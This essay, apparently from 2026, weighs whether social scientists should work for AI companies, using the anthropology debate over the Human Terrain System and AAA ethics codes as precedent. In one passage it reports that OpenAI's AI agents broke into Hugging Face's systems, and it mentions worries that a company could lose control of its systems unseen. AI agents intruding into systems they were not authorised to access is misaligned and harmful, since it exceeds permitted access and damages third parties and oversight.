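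Insiders at AI companies still seem able to see danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. When Coxon resigned, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

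Coxon complains that these people see the danger and keep working. He told *Time* that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people put their heads down and tried to make their own part as safe as possible. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and resigned in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not give a specific reason for leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about Anthropic. Still, for a social scientist considering a job, these accounts suggest a different worry from Gusterson's, that researchers may keep their beliefs but gradually raise the level of risk at which they would quit.

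### Others will do it worse

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton 2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues feel they are in a bind, because if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm.

If the best-qualified anthropologists stay away and the army goes ahead without them, villagers may get worse anthropologists. The Human Terrain System gives this worry some support. Zenia Helbig, a former member, complained that the programme was desperate enough to hire almost anyone who could pass for an academic or regional expert, and that nobody discussed informed consent in four months of training. Her account also supports refusing, because a programme that does not discuss consent is a poor place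 for a conscientious anthropologist to do good work.

Everyone in a race can make the replacement argument, that someone worse would otherwise do the work. A safety researcher stays because a careless one would take the job. Coxon describes Anthropic as reasoning the same way about its competitors, and Bengio notes that people make the same claim about the US and China. Each of them may be right about the alternative, but together they keep the race going. Bengio rejects the argument because, he says, no company and neither country is ready to build AI safely. That doesn't fully answer it, since one unready company could still be much more dangerous than another. Coxon's better answer is that anyone who joins such a gamble should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available, and he believes agreements between companies have become more feasible.

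When one anthropologist or psychologist turns down a job, the employer approaches another candidate, but when most of the profession refuses, the employer has to hire less qualified people, pay more or explain to the public why the job is hard to fill. A pledge lets people refuse together and shows each signatory that others have signed. It works less well if people from other fields can do the job, and AI companies recruit from many fields.

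### Who will see what happens inside

The student defending the Human Terrain System noticed a map in a library at the University of California, Berkeley, with pins marking where anthropologists had done their dissertation research over a hundred years. Iraq had no pins, and Afghanistan had one, more than fifty years old. The student proposed the term "escorted ethnography" for fieldwork under military protection, in which the anthropologist could be a witness for civilians whom both the army and the insurgents misrepresented. The student thought that anthropologists who refused to go were waiting for the violence to end before they would study it.

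AI companies also control access to much of what outsiders would need to see. Benton thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, so that someone outside the companies could check. As his move shows, people can refuse to work for AI companies and still scrutinise them.

Outside evaluators still need people inside to talk to. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's technical contact at OpenAI for its investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. OpenAI later fired Korbak and two colleagues, reportedly over the handling of sensitive information, and they deny having been the source of a press leak. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that safety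 staff "see risks before anyone else" and that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, but it shows the weakness in the case for staying as a witness, since an employer can fire the witness and the remaining staff may then keep quiet.

### Colleagues who never took the job

One of the AAA board's five objections to the Human Terrain System in October 2007 was that it could harm anthropologists who had no part in it. People around the world who associated anthropology with the US military might stop trusting fieldworkers, or attack them and the people they studied. Boas had feared much the same in 1919. Defenders of the programme could answer that fieldworkers had already faced such suspicion in the 1960s. Putting more anthropologists in uniform probably added to the suspicion, but nobody could say how much.

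The argument is weaker for AI because a psychologist at an AI company is unlikely to put other psychologists in physical danger. The more likely harm is to their credibility, if the public starts to assume that anyone who publishes on AI has worked for a developer or hopes to.

### Politics or professional ethics

Some people who opposed the wars thought the Network and the AAA had chosen the wrong argument. Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international politics, wrote about the Human Terrain System and the "seduction of ethics" in *Security Dialogue* in 2012. She argued that debating the programme as a matter of professional ethics hides the political dispute over the war itself. Kristian Williams made a similar case in "Armed Social Science" (2016), an essay for MERIP, which publishes writing on Middle Eastern politics. Williams thought the right side had won when the programme ended, but that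 most of the arguments that helped it win were bad.

Williams separates general moral claims, which apply to everyone, from politics, which concerns how society should distribute power, and from professional ethics, which binds only the members of an occupation. Accountants who disagree about everything else can still agree that it is wrong to falsify accounts. Williams thinks professional ethics is too narrow a basis for objecting to war, because it gives anthropologists a reason to refuse that nobody else has. They could escape it by moving to the criminology department or joining the Marines. Physicists who refuse to build bombs do so because bombs are bad, and it would be odd for them to object that bombs are bad physics. Price argued that the army's counterinsurgency manual used crude anthropology because it offered an "engineering-friendly, false promise" of managing other cultures.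 Williams thinks this might be true, but that it invites the reply that the army needs better anthropologists.

Williams also finds the professional rules too broad. A duty never to harm the interests of the people one studies makes sense when those people are vulnerable, but it would also require researchers to protect police forces and stock traders. Criminology could not exist under such a rule, and economists know that every policy has losers. If social scientists may harm nobody, their work will tend to keep the powerful in power. Williams would rather campaign against the war first, in public and alongside everyone else, and establish a professional standard of non-collaboration afterwards.

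The student defending the Human Terrain System reached a related conclusion. Critics kept complaining that nobody had proved the programme saved lives, and the student asked whether they would accept it if it did. If the war was unjust, the programme's success could not make it acceptable to them. The student wanted them to make that case openly instead of accusing the programme of ethical violations they had not shown.

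Price partly answered this when he told Keller that the Second World War was "a vastly different war politically" from Vietnam or Iraq but raised the same ethical issues: whether researchers use deceit, and whether people can refuse to talk to them without consequences. A rule against deceit and coercion applies in a just war too, so it is not just a way of opposing the war. But an anthropologist who worked openly, with people who were truly free to refuse, could help an occupying army without breaking that rule. The Network's objection to occupation therefore also needed a political judgement, which it made in its pledge.

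Bengio, Coxon and Robinson largely avoid the problem because they appeal to the danger to everyone rather than to a professional code. Under their argument, a psychologist and a programmer have the same reason to leave. But an association of psychologists or anthropologists has no special expertise on the main question, how dangerous the AI race is. It knows much more about what its members owe the people they study, and that knowledge alone cannot justify telling them to refuse every job at an AI company.

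## The case for working inside under stated conditions

A professional association can still judge particular jobs. In the American Anthropological Association's *Final Report* (2007) on work with US security and intelligence agencies, a commission of eight anthropologists tried to separate acceptable jobs from unacceptable ones. It found "nothing inherently unethical" in choosing to work for such an agency, though it did not encourage anyone to do so. In its view, an anthropologist could take a job that met certain conditions and should turn down or leave one that did not.

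The AAA's board had authorised the commission in November 2005, partly to settle whether the association's newsletter should carry job advertisements from security agencies. The commission's members included Kerry Fosher of Marine Corps Intelligence Activity and Laura McNamara of Sandia National Laboratories, which does national security work for the government. David Price, another member, belonged to the Network of Concerned Anthropologists, but its pledge was narrow enough for him to sign the commission's report.

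The members did not want the ethics of a job to depend on whether a war was justified, so they looked for standards that would apply to both the Second World War and Vietnam. They also thought that refusing to help could do harm. Their chair, James Peacock, described the dilemma to the news site Inside Higher Ed. If the Pentagon asks an anthropologist about a group they once studied, the answer might help officials hurt the group, but officials who get no answer might also do something harmful.

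McNamara and another commission member, George Marcus, identified more than thirty anthropologists who worked with military or intelligence agencies and heard from about eighteen. Most of those doing active research were studying the organisations that employed them, for example how information moved through a bureaucracy. None reported fieldwork among foreign populations. Inside Higher Ed reported that at the AAA's annual meeting, Daniel Segal of Pitzer College doubted that this group was representative, because he did not trust the agencies to point the commission to everyone. McNamara replied that "we can't deal with things we don't know about". The commission had found people mainly through a mailing list and its members' own contacts, so it was unlikely to find anyone doing secret fieldwork. The interviews are good evidence that harmless jobs exist, but poor evidence of how common harmful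 ones are. The case for working under conditions requires only that harmless jobs exist and can be told apart from harmful ones.

### Four principles and a grid

The commission began with four principles. Anthropologists should do no harm, should not deceive people about who they are and what they are doing, should put the people they study first, and should keep their work open enough for others to read and criticise.

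Members of the AAA immediately disagreed about the first. Carolyn Fluehr-Lobban, who sat on the commission, told the meeting that many anthropologists in government work talk about "doing less harm". They accept that the military hurts people and say that their advice reduces the harm. David Vine, an organiser of the Network, called this a complete violation of the code. He did not want to help justify work on the ground that "we kill 17 people instead of 20", and added that nobody had shown that the advice reduced the harm.

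Robert Rubinstein, an anthropologist who had studied UN peacekeepers since the 1980s, defends the idea of doing less harm in *Ethics, Engagement, and Experience* (2011). He compares advising an army to harm reduction in drug policy, where health workers make drug use safer for people without endorsing the laws and policies that harm them. He thinks every response to a harmful institution, including refusal, trades some harms against others. The commission did not choose between Vine's reading of the principle, which would rule out most advice to an army at war, and Rubinstein's, which would allow a good deal of it.

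Fosher drew up a table for describing a job, with eleven columns that each cover one feature of the work. The anthropologist starts with who pays and who employs them. These can differ, since a university researcher may be working on a Pentagon contract. Next come the source of the material, which may be new fieldwork or existing documents, and the type of work, such as research or teaching. Then the anthropologist records who or what they will study or teach about, and who is meant to benefit. Three columns record from whom the anthropologist hides the sponsor or employer, the results, and the beneficiary. The last column is for intent, which ranges from reducing the chance of violent conflict to increasing the ability of the US to hurt or destabilise a group.

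Fosher then described the combination of conditions that worried the commission most. In it, a US security organisation employs an anthropologist to do original fieldwork on a group that interests it. The anthropologist hides the sponsor, the beneficiary and the results from both the people studied and other scholars, and the purpose of the work is to increase American power to do harm.

Changing a few conditions of a project can change whether it is ethical. In one of the commission's examples, an anthropologist helps US special forces get medical supplies to a remote town in northern Afghanistan and agrees not to publish an account of it. The townspeople know what is happening, so the work is secret only from other scholars. The commission thought this raised a real question about academic openness, but a very different one from that raised by advising officials on how to infiltrate local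 institutions in a combat zone. Inside Higher Ed's *Panel of anthropologists rejects idea of trying to bar scholars* pointed out that the commission left room for classified research to be ethical.

The table has no weights or scores, so a reader still has to judge how much each entry matters. To show how, the commission gave short verdicts on five imaginary anthropologists:

- One who joined the Human Terrain System, which the AAA's board had already rejected, would probably be unable to keep to the code.
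- One who taught soldiers bound for Iraq about its culture could do so if the teaching stayed within the code.
- One who studied the military as an organisation could accept the job, but should settle beforehand what they would be free to publish.
- One who examined the bodies of people killed in a military incursion, to help prosecute those responsible, would still have to consider whom the work could harm.
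- One who advised on protecting cultural sites in wartime could do so openly.

The table also leaves out the strongest reason for refusing. In a note to it, Fosher set aside the debate about whether it is acceptable to work within a flawed system. She also pointed out that researchers cannot control how others use their work, which limits how much a good intention should count in a job's favour. Someone who believes, like Jacob Coxon, that an AI company is gambling with everyone's lives will not find an answer to that objection in the table, even if the particular job is harmless.

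### Secrecy and compartmented work

The commission's rule of thumb was that the risk of an ethical violation grows with the danger to the people studied and with the level of secrecy. It therefore advised anthropologists near classified work to welcome an ethics review board, even though it thought most boards were a burden. It considered a sponsor who would not let a board see the research design either suspect or "dreadfully naïve".

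That advice is harder to follow at an AI company. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that industry and non-profits lack the infrastructure for formal ethics review, which hinders research on people, especially when the risks are high. A company can still use an outside ethics board, so a psychologist can reasonably make outside review a condition of taking the job.

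The commission was strictest about compartmented work, in which researchers contribute to a larger project without knowing what their colleagues are doing or how the parts fit together. It found it hard to see how anyone could study people ethically this way. Researchers who don't know how their findings will be used cannot tell the people they study what the risks are, so those people's consent means little. The commission said that anthropologists should avoid such projects "at all costs". It also said that an anthropologist whose sponsor asks for secret research on people who don't know they are being studied should explain the legal and ethical problems and then refuse. The American Anthropological Association still defines compartmented work in its guidance, *Be Open and Honest Regarding Your Work*.

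The commission had not heard of any current projects of this kind, and admitted that it probably would not have, but there were past ones. *Buying a Piece of Anthropology* (Price 2007) describes how the CIA paid for research on interrogation and mind control in the 1950s and 1960s through its MK-Ultra programme. Much of the money went through foundations that looked independent, and most of the academics who received it did not know where it came from. According to a 1963 CIA report, the agency dealt with each specialist separately and did not tell them about parallel research in their own field.

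One recipient was the psychiatrist Raymond Prince, who studied traditional healing among the Yoruba in Nigeria. A CIA document shows that the agency hoped to use the study to learn about little-known drugs and identify promising young people. Decades later, Prince came to believe that the agency had also wanted material for psychological warfare. Because he did not know the agency's aims at the time, he could not have warned the Nigerians he worked with, and he would have filled in Fosher's table wrongly. Her method works only if the researcher can find out who is paying and why, so a refusal to answer those questions is a reason to turn down the job.

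The commission was much less sure about computer models. It had noticed agencies recruiting anthropologists to help build "predictive" modelling and simulation tools for policymakers, such as models of social networks. It wrote that how the ethics code applied to these projects was "not well-defined" and needed watching. Anthropologists knew little about the methods or about how officials make policy, yet the tools could affect people's lives. Under the code, an anthropologist's main duty is to the people they study, but someone who builds a model may work entirely from existing data, and officials may use it in ways that affect people who had no part in the research. Social scientists who help to train a chatbot are in a similar position, because most of the people it affects never took part in their research.

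### Two invented jobs at an AI company

The commission's method can be tried on two jobs open to the same psychologist at an imaginary AI developer. In the first, the psychologist studies whether people come to rely too much on the company's chatbot. Volunteers use it for four weeks, the consent form names the company, an outside board approves the plan, and the company agrees beforehand to publish the results. In the second, the psychologist tests which chatbot messages persuade residents of a city to support a new airport. The company is doing this for a client it will not name, and it tells participants that they are helping to improve a writing tool. Only the client will see the results.

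| | Reliance study (invented) | Persuasion test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The AI developer | An unnamed client |
| Employer | The AI developer | The AI developer |
| Source of material | New experiment on volunteers | New experiment on volunteers |
| People studied | 1,000 chatbot users | 1,000 residents of the city |
| Beneficiary | Users, other researchers and the developer | The client |
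| Who is kept in the dark | Nobody | The participants, the public and, on the client's identity, the psychologist |
| Intent | To find out whether heavy use makes people dependent | To win support for the airport |

The two studies have the same employer and source of material, so these cannot explain why the verdicts differ. The reliance study passes on all four principles, as long as the psychologist plans for participants who become distressed or dependent. The persuasion test fails because it deceives participants and because the psychologist does not know who will use the findings. The psychologist could not fix either fault by promising to behave well.

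Suppose the company relents and agrees to name the client and tell participants the real purpose. Only the public is now uninformed, which makes the job more like the delivery of medical supplies in Afghanistan. But the townspeople there knew about the help, whereas the client here wants to use the findings on residents who never took part and may not know that the messages were designed to influence them. The participants cannot consent for their neighbours. A cautious psychologist would still refuse, though the method no longer requires refusal as clearly.

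Now suppose the developer wants the test so that it can train the chatbot not to use the most manipulative messages, and withholds the details because manipulators could use them. The commission distinguished secrecy that protects the people studied from secrecy that protects an employer. Withholding a method of manipulation protects the public, so this version is much easier to defend even though it is unpublished. But the company could also use that reason as an excuse, so the psychologist would need a way to check that it trained the chatbot as promised.

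The reliance study has a real counterpart in a four-week experiment on ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers obtained approval from an outside board, asked for explicit consent to analyse each participant's data, and publicly registered their questions before they began. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), written by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reports the results for 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have used it more. Still, OpenAI helped to produce and publish a finding that was unfavourable to its product.

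A study can do well in the table and still be biased, because Fosher's columns record whether anyone conceals the results, but not whether the company chose the question or saw the answer before deciding what to release. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that companies can be selectively open, making their research look impartial while they keep substantial influence over its findings. Registering questions in advance lets outsiders see if one goes missing, but they cannot see a study that the company decided never to start.

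### What a salary does to conditions

Critics of this position argue that people stop insisting on their conditions once they need the job. One professor at the 2007 meeting said that scholars did military work mainly for the money, and proposed expelling them and refunding their last five years of dues. The commission's interviews partly support him. Few of the interviewees had planned a military career, and funding and colleagues' contacts had drawn many of them in.

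The commission wrote that the ethics of consulting change when consultants live entirely on fees and depend on the same organisations for future work. Fosher and Robert Albro, another member, were especially worried about loosely defined new posts, where people feel half outside the institution and therefore safe, but then get to know their colleagues. In an example they gave "from experience", an officer about to deploy asks for help keeping his 19-year-old soldiers from starting conflicts. They said it is very hard to look at him and refuse on the grounds that he serves a flawed system. That pressure has little to do with money. A psychologist at an AI company may feel it from an engineer who sincerely wants to make a chatbot safer for lonely teenagers.

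Rubinstein saw how dependence makes people less willing to speak up. In 1999 he accepted an invitation to a conference organised for the CIA, after colleagues agreed that he should go as long as nothing about it was covert. He was the only speaker that day the organisers did not already know. Several of the others began by saying they were not tenured professors, which he took as an excuse for not testing their assumptions. Rubinstein advises anthropologists to keep moving between the two worlds and belong fully to neither. When officers asked him to make soldiers culturally sensitive in a ninety-minute briefing, he concluded that anthropologists should not simply give clients what they want, a rule that is easier to follow for those whose income does not come from the client.

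Four members of the commission later tried to collect ethical dilemmas from anthropologists in security work for a casebook. In *Anthropologists in the Securityscape*, Albro, Marcus and colleagues (2012) write that they got surprisingly few responses and that several people could not think of a single dilemma. The editors concluded that they had been wrong to assume everyone in the field must have one. Critics could read the same result as a sign that insiders had stopped noticing dilemmas. The responses are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show which is right.

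The commission's remedy was for anthropologists to settle the terms before accepting a job. They should ask how much control they will have over the design and the data, whether they can interpret the results freely, and which other parts of the institution may use what they collect, and for what. Turning down a job is easier than leaving one after coming to depend on the salary. It would also help to tie each condition to a definite event. A psychologist who plans to leave if the company refuses an outside review will know when that has happened, but one who plans to leave if the work becomes unethical can keep putting off the decision.

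The commission also wanted experienced anthropologists to counsel colleagues who were unsure about a job. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements and corporate secrecy can stop technology company employees from discussing their work with outsiders, so they may find it difficult to get such counsel. The objection is strong against full-time employees who have not stated their conditions, but weaker against researchers with written terms and a university post to return to, such as the economists who joined Google and Anthropic on leave.

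### The disagreement over openness

The commission's members reported that they agreed on their general position but not on how open the work had to be. Price had told Inside Higher Ed in 2006 that he would be inclined to answer an intelligence agency's questions only if he could post all his answers online afterwards. That condition would rule out the Afghan medical example, which Fosher included to show that secrecy is sometimes the lesser concern. The commission advised individuals to publish "to the extent possible", which Price and Fosher could both accept because it does not specify the extent.

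The commission's table treats concealment as something to weigh against a job's other features, but the commission also asked the AAA to consider restoring its 1971 secrecy clauses, including the ban on research whose results the anthropologist could not freely publish. If the AAA restored that ban, both the persuasion test and the defensive version meant to make the chatbot less manipulative would violate the code, even if every participant knew the client's name.

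Part of the secrecy came from anthropologists themselves. Military contacts told the commission that a small but significant share of their academic consultants asked them to keep their involvement quiet. One academic who did contract work for the Defense Department joked that he was "trying to stay in the closet so I don't lose friends". McNamara thought that a more civil discussion would make people more willing to tell colleagues about their work. This is plausible for harmless jobs, where people fear only disapproval, but it would not help when a sponsor insists on silence. Price and Fosher could still have given a student opposite advice about a contract with that condition.

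## The case for the same duties whoever pays

Price and Fosher disagreed about work for armies and intelligence agencies, but the 1971 ban on secret research also covered any report that a hospital or company kept private. Objections from anthropologists who worked for such clients helped shape a third position, the view that anthropologists owe the same duties to the people they study whether a university, an army or a company is paying.

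Fosher's table begins with who pays and who employs the anthropologist. On this third view, the ethics of a job depend on whether people know what the research is for, whether they freely agree to it and whether it hurts them. Neither the funder nor the employer counts for or against the job by itself.

### When the client owns the report

In the 1960s the great majority of American anthropologists worked at universities, where publishing is part of the job. From 1986 most worked for companies, government agencies, charities and consultancies. There the client commissions and pays for a study and usually decides who reads it. Many anthropologists in these jobs thought professors had written the 1971 code for other professors.

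In 1988 the National Association for the Practice of Anthropology (NAPA), which represents anthropologists who work for clients and employers outside universities, published its own guidelines. Four members of a practitioners' network in southern California wrote the first draft. The *Prior NAPA Ethical Guidelines* were as strict as the 1971 code about honesty towards the people studied, who were to receive "full and timely disclosure" of the aims, methods and sponsorship of the work. They asked members in general terms to publish information about their work, but did not require any particular client's report to be public. Before signing a contract, the anthropologist was to read it carefully, decide whether the work was fair to the people it would affect, ask how the client meant to use the results and find out how much the public could see. After signing, the anthropologist was to carry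 out the terms, but if the employer later asked for something unethical, they were to explain the conflict, propose an alternative and leave if that failed.

NAPA's members had to ask about publication but could accept work that would never be made public. The 1971 code put the people studied first, whereas NAPA's members were to "respect and consider" the welfare of everyone affected by their work. This duty covered more people but was weaker. NAPA explained that applied work often helps some people at the expense of others. For example, an anthropologist hired by a factory's owners would not have to oppose its closure, but would have to tell them how closure would affect the workers and make sure the owners heard the workers' views.

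In 1990 the AAA rewrote its *Principles* along similar lines. It dropped the ban on research whose results could not be published, and broadened the section on sponsors to cover "employers, clients and sponsors". Anthropologists could now keep results private as long as they made this clear to everyone concerned from the start, but their first duty was still to the people they studied.

This change shows a drawback of having one set of rules for every payer. The AAA could not relax its secrecy rule for hospitals without also relaxing it for armies. In 1990, for reasons that had little to do with war, it dropped the clause that critics of the Human Terrain System most wanted when the program began recruiting in 2007.

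### The commission of 1995

The commission that persuaded the American Anthropological Association to stop hearing complaints in 1995 also gave the fullest argument for equal duties. Its final report recommended that the association's code make no distinction by funder, site or purpose, or between academic and proprietary research, and stated that "the same ethical duties apply in all cases." The code would cover anyone who used anthropological training at work, including people a company had hired for that training, but not anthropologists whose jobs had nothing to do with it.

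The commission took advice from Bernard Gert, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who specialised in professional codes. In Gert's account, people may justifiably break a moral rule only if everyone in the same situation may break it too, and everyone knows this. If a consultant may withhold a report because the client wants it private, an army contractor may do the same, unless working for an army makes the situation different. The commission conceded that people would disagree about what counts as "the same situation", and much of the quarrel over funders is about this.

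A defender of equal duties can say that, once the other facts about a project are known, who pays for it has no bearing on whether it is wrong. A project that endangers or deceives villagers would be just as wrong if a charity had paid for it. If a project does neither, army funding does not make it harmful. The anthropologist Lawrence Rosen, quoted in the Middle East Forum's *Anthropologists Condemn Defense Department Project*, said that anthropologists cannot "draw a line between legitimate and illegitimate employers" and that the best they can do is be transparent.

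This works well when the other facts are known. Usually nobody knows at the outset how an employer will use the findings, and then the employer's record is some of the best evidence available. The code that the American Anthropological Association (1998) adopted on the commission's advice allows for this. Under it, open research is ethical "regardless of the source of funding", but anthropologists should also review a prospective employer's past activities and future goals before committing themselves. Anthropologists therefore owe the people they study the same duties in every job, but have more to investigate before accepting some jobs than others.

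The commission's second argument concerned the people studied. The AAA's principles at the time required members to "respect, protect and promote" the rights and welfare of everyone affected by their work. The commission objected to "promote". People in most communities disagree about what is good for them, and the commission thought it presumptuous for an outsider to decide. Information also helps some people and hurts others, and the researcher cannot choose who will use it. Finally, some groups do not deserve the help. The commission named hate groups, terrorists and drug cartels.

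The commission made advocacy a personal choice but kept the duties to do no harm, to be open, to obtain informed consent, to warn people about possible outcomes and to weigh risks against benefits. But the cartel is also a problem for the duty to do no harm, since an accurate study of how it moves money could harm it badly. Kristian Williams later raised the same objection to rules that protect police forces and stock traders. The commission had explained why anthropologists need not help everyone they study, but it had not explained why they may never harm any of them.

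Practitioners influenced the new code directly. It acknowledges using some of NAPA's language, and a sentence asking each person to make "carefully considered ethical choices" and explain the reasoning behind them appears almost word for word in both. As first published, the new code was vaguer than NAPA's. It called for researchers to share their findings with other scholars "whenever possible" and had no separate rule on secret research.

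### The fight to bring the clause back

On 30 November 2007, at the AAA's annual business meeting, Terry Turner proposed restoring four passages from 1971, including a rule against giving sponsors any report that the public could not also read. His motion cited anthropologists' growing involvement with the US military as a reason, but the rule was not limited to military work. Inside Higher Ed's *Anthropologists vote to restore strict anti-secrecy rule* reported that the motion's sponsor confirmed it would also apply to work for corporations.

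Turner's motion passed, but it was only advisory to the board because Turner had not filed it 30 days in advance. Another member, John Kelly, expected the board to weaken it. The meeting also passed his motion asking the board, if it chose any other wording, to explain its "anti-democratic decisions to us very carefully" (American Anthropological Association, 2008).

Wiedman, NAPA's president, led the opposition. In *NAPA AAA Ethics Position 2008*, Wiedman (2008) called the old wording outdated and wrote that practitioners were now the majority of anthropologists with advanced degrees, and that companies, tribal governments and non-profits used their findings in daily decisions. Wiedman argued that the rule would penalise the hundreds of graduates each year who did not get university jobs, and that they would join other associations instead. Wiedman also pointed out that some restrictions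 honour people's need for privacy.

That last point is the best one, but it supports a much smaller exception than practitioners wanted. A tribal government may have good reason to keep the location of a sacred site out of print, and a researcher who respects this is protecting the people studied. Wiedman also defended confidentiality for a company that withholds a report on its customers, but that protects the company and doesn't follow from a duty to the people studied.

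The AAA's ethics committee worked with invited advisers, including David Price and NAPA's Niel Tashima. Its majority rejected the 1971 wording because it allowed no exceptions, even ones that the motion's supporters accepted, such as concealing the location of archaeological remains or threatened animals. Price told Keller that much of the worry over the secrecy rules came from people doing proprietary work in industry and had nothing to do with the military. He thought a stricter code could help them, because an employee could take it to an employer and renegotiate the terms. He said this had happened in other professions, but gave no examples.

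The board sent members a compromise, which they approved in February 2009 by 87 to 13 percent. The code (American Anthropological Association 2009) forbids clandestine research and any deception about sponsorship, goals or expected effects. Reports to a sponsor need not be public, but anthropologists should not withhold results from the people they studied if they share them with others. This is still demanding for corporate work, since an anthropologist who reports to a company on its customers should let those customers see the findings.

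The code then allows exceptions, "particularly" to protect participants' safety, dignity or privacy, or to protect "intellectual property". It does not specify whose property, so a company could claim that this covers its own reports. The code was deliberately ambiguous about military work. According to Inside Higher Ed's *Anthropologists Toughen Ethics Code*, the association's leaders said that some scholars would read the new wording as a ban on classified research and others would not. Turner's supporters had won a rule against lying to the people studied, but not the rule against private reports.

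In a comment on *Latest AAA Ethics and Human Terrain Roundup* (2009), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, a reader proposed a compromise in which standard contracts would let a client keep results confidential for a limited time and then require the client to release them. The reader expected long negotiations over data that keeps its value for years, such as the purchase histories behind Amazon's book recommendations. AI companies' records of conversations are data of this kind.

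### From prohibitions to principles

The board had already decided that the whole code needed rewriting. Members approved the new code in November 2012 with 93 percent of the vote. Jaschik (2012) described it as a move away from a legal-style list of prohibitions towards general principles. The code has seven, with titles such as "Do No Harm" and "Make Your Results Accessible", each followed by discussion and further reading.

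The table compares the wording on secrecy and harm across four decades.

| Code | Secrecy | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | No secret research, and no reports to sponsors "that are not also available to the general public" | The people studied "must come first"; members must do everything they can to protect their physical, social and psychological welfare |
| 1990 | Results may stay private if the anthropologist makes this clear to everyone from the start | The interests of the people studied "take precedence over other considerations" |
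| 1998 | Members should share findings with scholars "whenever possible"; no separate rule on secret research | Members must do "everything in their power" to ensure that research does not harm the safety, dignity or privacy of the people they work with |
| 2009 | No clandestine research; members should not withhold from participants what they share with others, with exceptions | Members "must ensure that they do not harm" the people they work with or others whom the research might reasonably affect |
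| 2012 | No secretive research that deceives participants; compartmented research is "ethically problematic"; participants may agree to limited release | Doing no harm is "a primary ethical obligation" and can outweigh the search for knowledge; members should also weigh unintended effects |

In 1971 anthropologists owed openness to the public, and anyone was entitled to read their reports. Since 2009 they have owed it mainly to the people they study, who since 2012 have been able to agree beforehand that only the client will see the results. Proprietary research is therefore legitimate, but only with participants' free and informed consent. Meanwhile, the protection against harm has expanded from the people studied to others whom the work might affect. People outside the study now have a stronger claim not to be harmed, though they have lost the right to know the findings.

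The American Anthropological Association's 2012 *AAA Statement on Ethics* is also the clearest statement of equal treatment. It mentions proprietary and classified research together and applies the same questions to both. Its warning about compartmented work covers private and government projects, classified or not. A company that will not tell its researcher what a study is for therefore gets no more leeway than an intelligence agency.

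General principles are easier than specific rules to apply to work that nobody foresaw in 2012, such as training a chatbot, but they give an employee less to bargain with. If Price is right that staff can use a code to renegotiate their terms, they need a sentence they can show to a manager, and "no secret research" would help them more than "raises ethical questions".

### Equal duties and unequal power

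Treating every payer alike can favour the powerful ones. Duties that attach to a study begin only once someone has decided to do it, and funders have a large say in that decision. In a mailing-list post, Price (1996) described documents he had obtained on the Cold War. He thought they showed that government and business had shaped which regions anthropologists studied, which questions interested funders and which university research centres were created. Even if every researcher involved had been honest with informants and harmed nobody, the field would still have learned mostly what its sponsors wanted to know.

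Price's evidence also weakens the case for special rules for companies, because many of the scholars he described worked at universities and were still subject to their funders' priorities. His history does support a duty that the AAA's codes barely mention, which is to ask who chose the research question and which questions went unasked.

Unequal power also affects what happens after the study begins. The 2012 statement tells anthropologists to be sensitive to differences in power. It advises those with job offers to check the contract for who owns the data and who approves publications, then negotiate, but notes that the employer "does not have to change their position". A tenured professor who loses that negotiation loses a project, while an employee may lose an income, so the employee sacrifices much more to keep the same duty.

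Defenders can answer that identical duties may require very different precautions. A duty to weigh unintended harm requires far more of a researcher whose findings will change a product with millions of users than of a student who interviews twenty people. This answer is good on harm but weaker on bargaining, because the people who must take the most precautions may also be the least free to insist on them.

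The National Association for the Practice of Anthropology has become more candid about the limits of the duty to avoid harm. Its *Guidelines for Ethical Practice 2018* urge members to "do some good" as well as avoid harm, and to keep asking for whom. But they acknowledge that some stakeholders will take precedence and that protecting everyone from harm "may be unrealistic" in some organisational roles. An employer could use that sentence as an excuse, though it probably describes many jobs more accurately than a promise to harm nobody.

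### An ethnographer and an economist at an AI company

Suppose an AI developer sends an ethnographer to spend a month in an insurance company's call centre, watching how staff use its chatbot. Under the 2012 principles, the ethnographer would tell staff that the developer is paying and wants to sell more software to call centres. The ethnographer would also make sure they could refuse to take part without trouble from the manager who arranged the visit. Staff would see the findings unless they had agreed beforehand not to. The ethnographer would have to consider whether the findings could help the insurer replace some of the staff, and warn them if so.

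A university ethnographer with a public grant would owe the same staff all of these things, including the warning about jobs, because the insurer can read a journal article as easily as a private report. Applying the same duties to academics makes their obligations stricter here, since they can no longer assume that research is harmless if no company paid for it.

An economist who studies usage records at the same developer never meets the users. The AAA's code does not bind economists, but one who accepted the same duties would be open about the company's role in the work. The economist would also not give the company's managers findings on job losses while withholding them from the users whose records produced them, unless those users had knowingly agreed. The same duties would apply to a professor who stays at a university and analyses the company's data by arrangement, including the duty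 to explain who supplied the data and who reviewed the paper.

Equal duties are hardest to apply to social scientists who help write a model's character, because they may not be doing research on anybody. The 1998 code extended its rules to applied work and told anthropologists to monitor its effects "on all persons affected". NAPA noted in 2018 that most writing on anthropological ethics still concerned research, and advised people in other roles to set aside extra time to think through their obligations. Monitoring a chatbot's effects would mean following what happens to millions of users, which an employee can do only if the company provides the data.

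## Do social scientists inside an institution change what it does?

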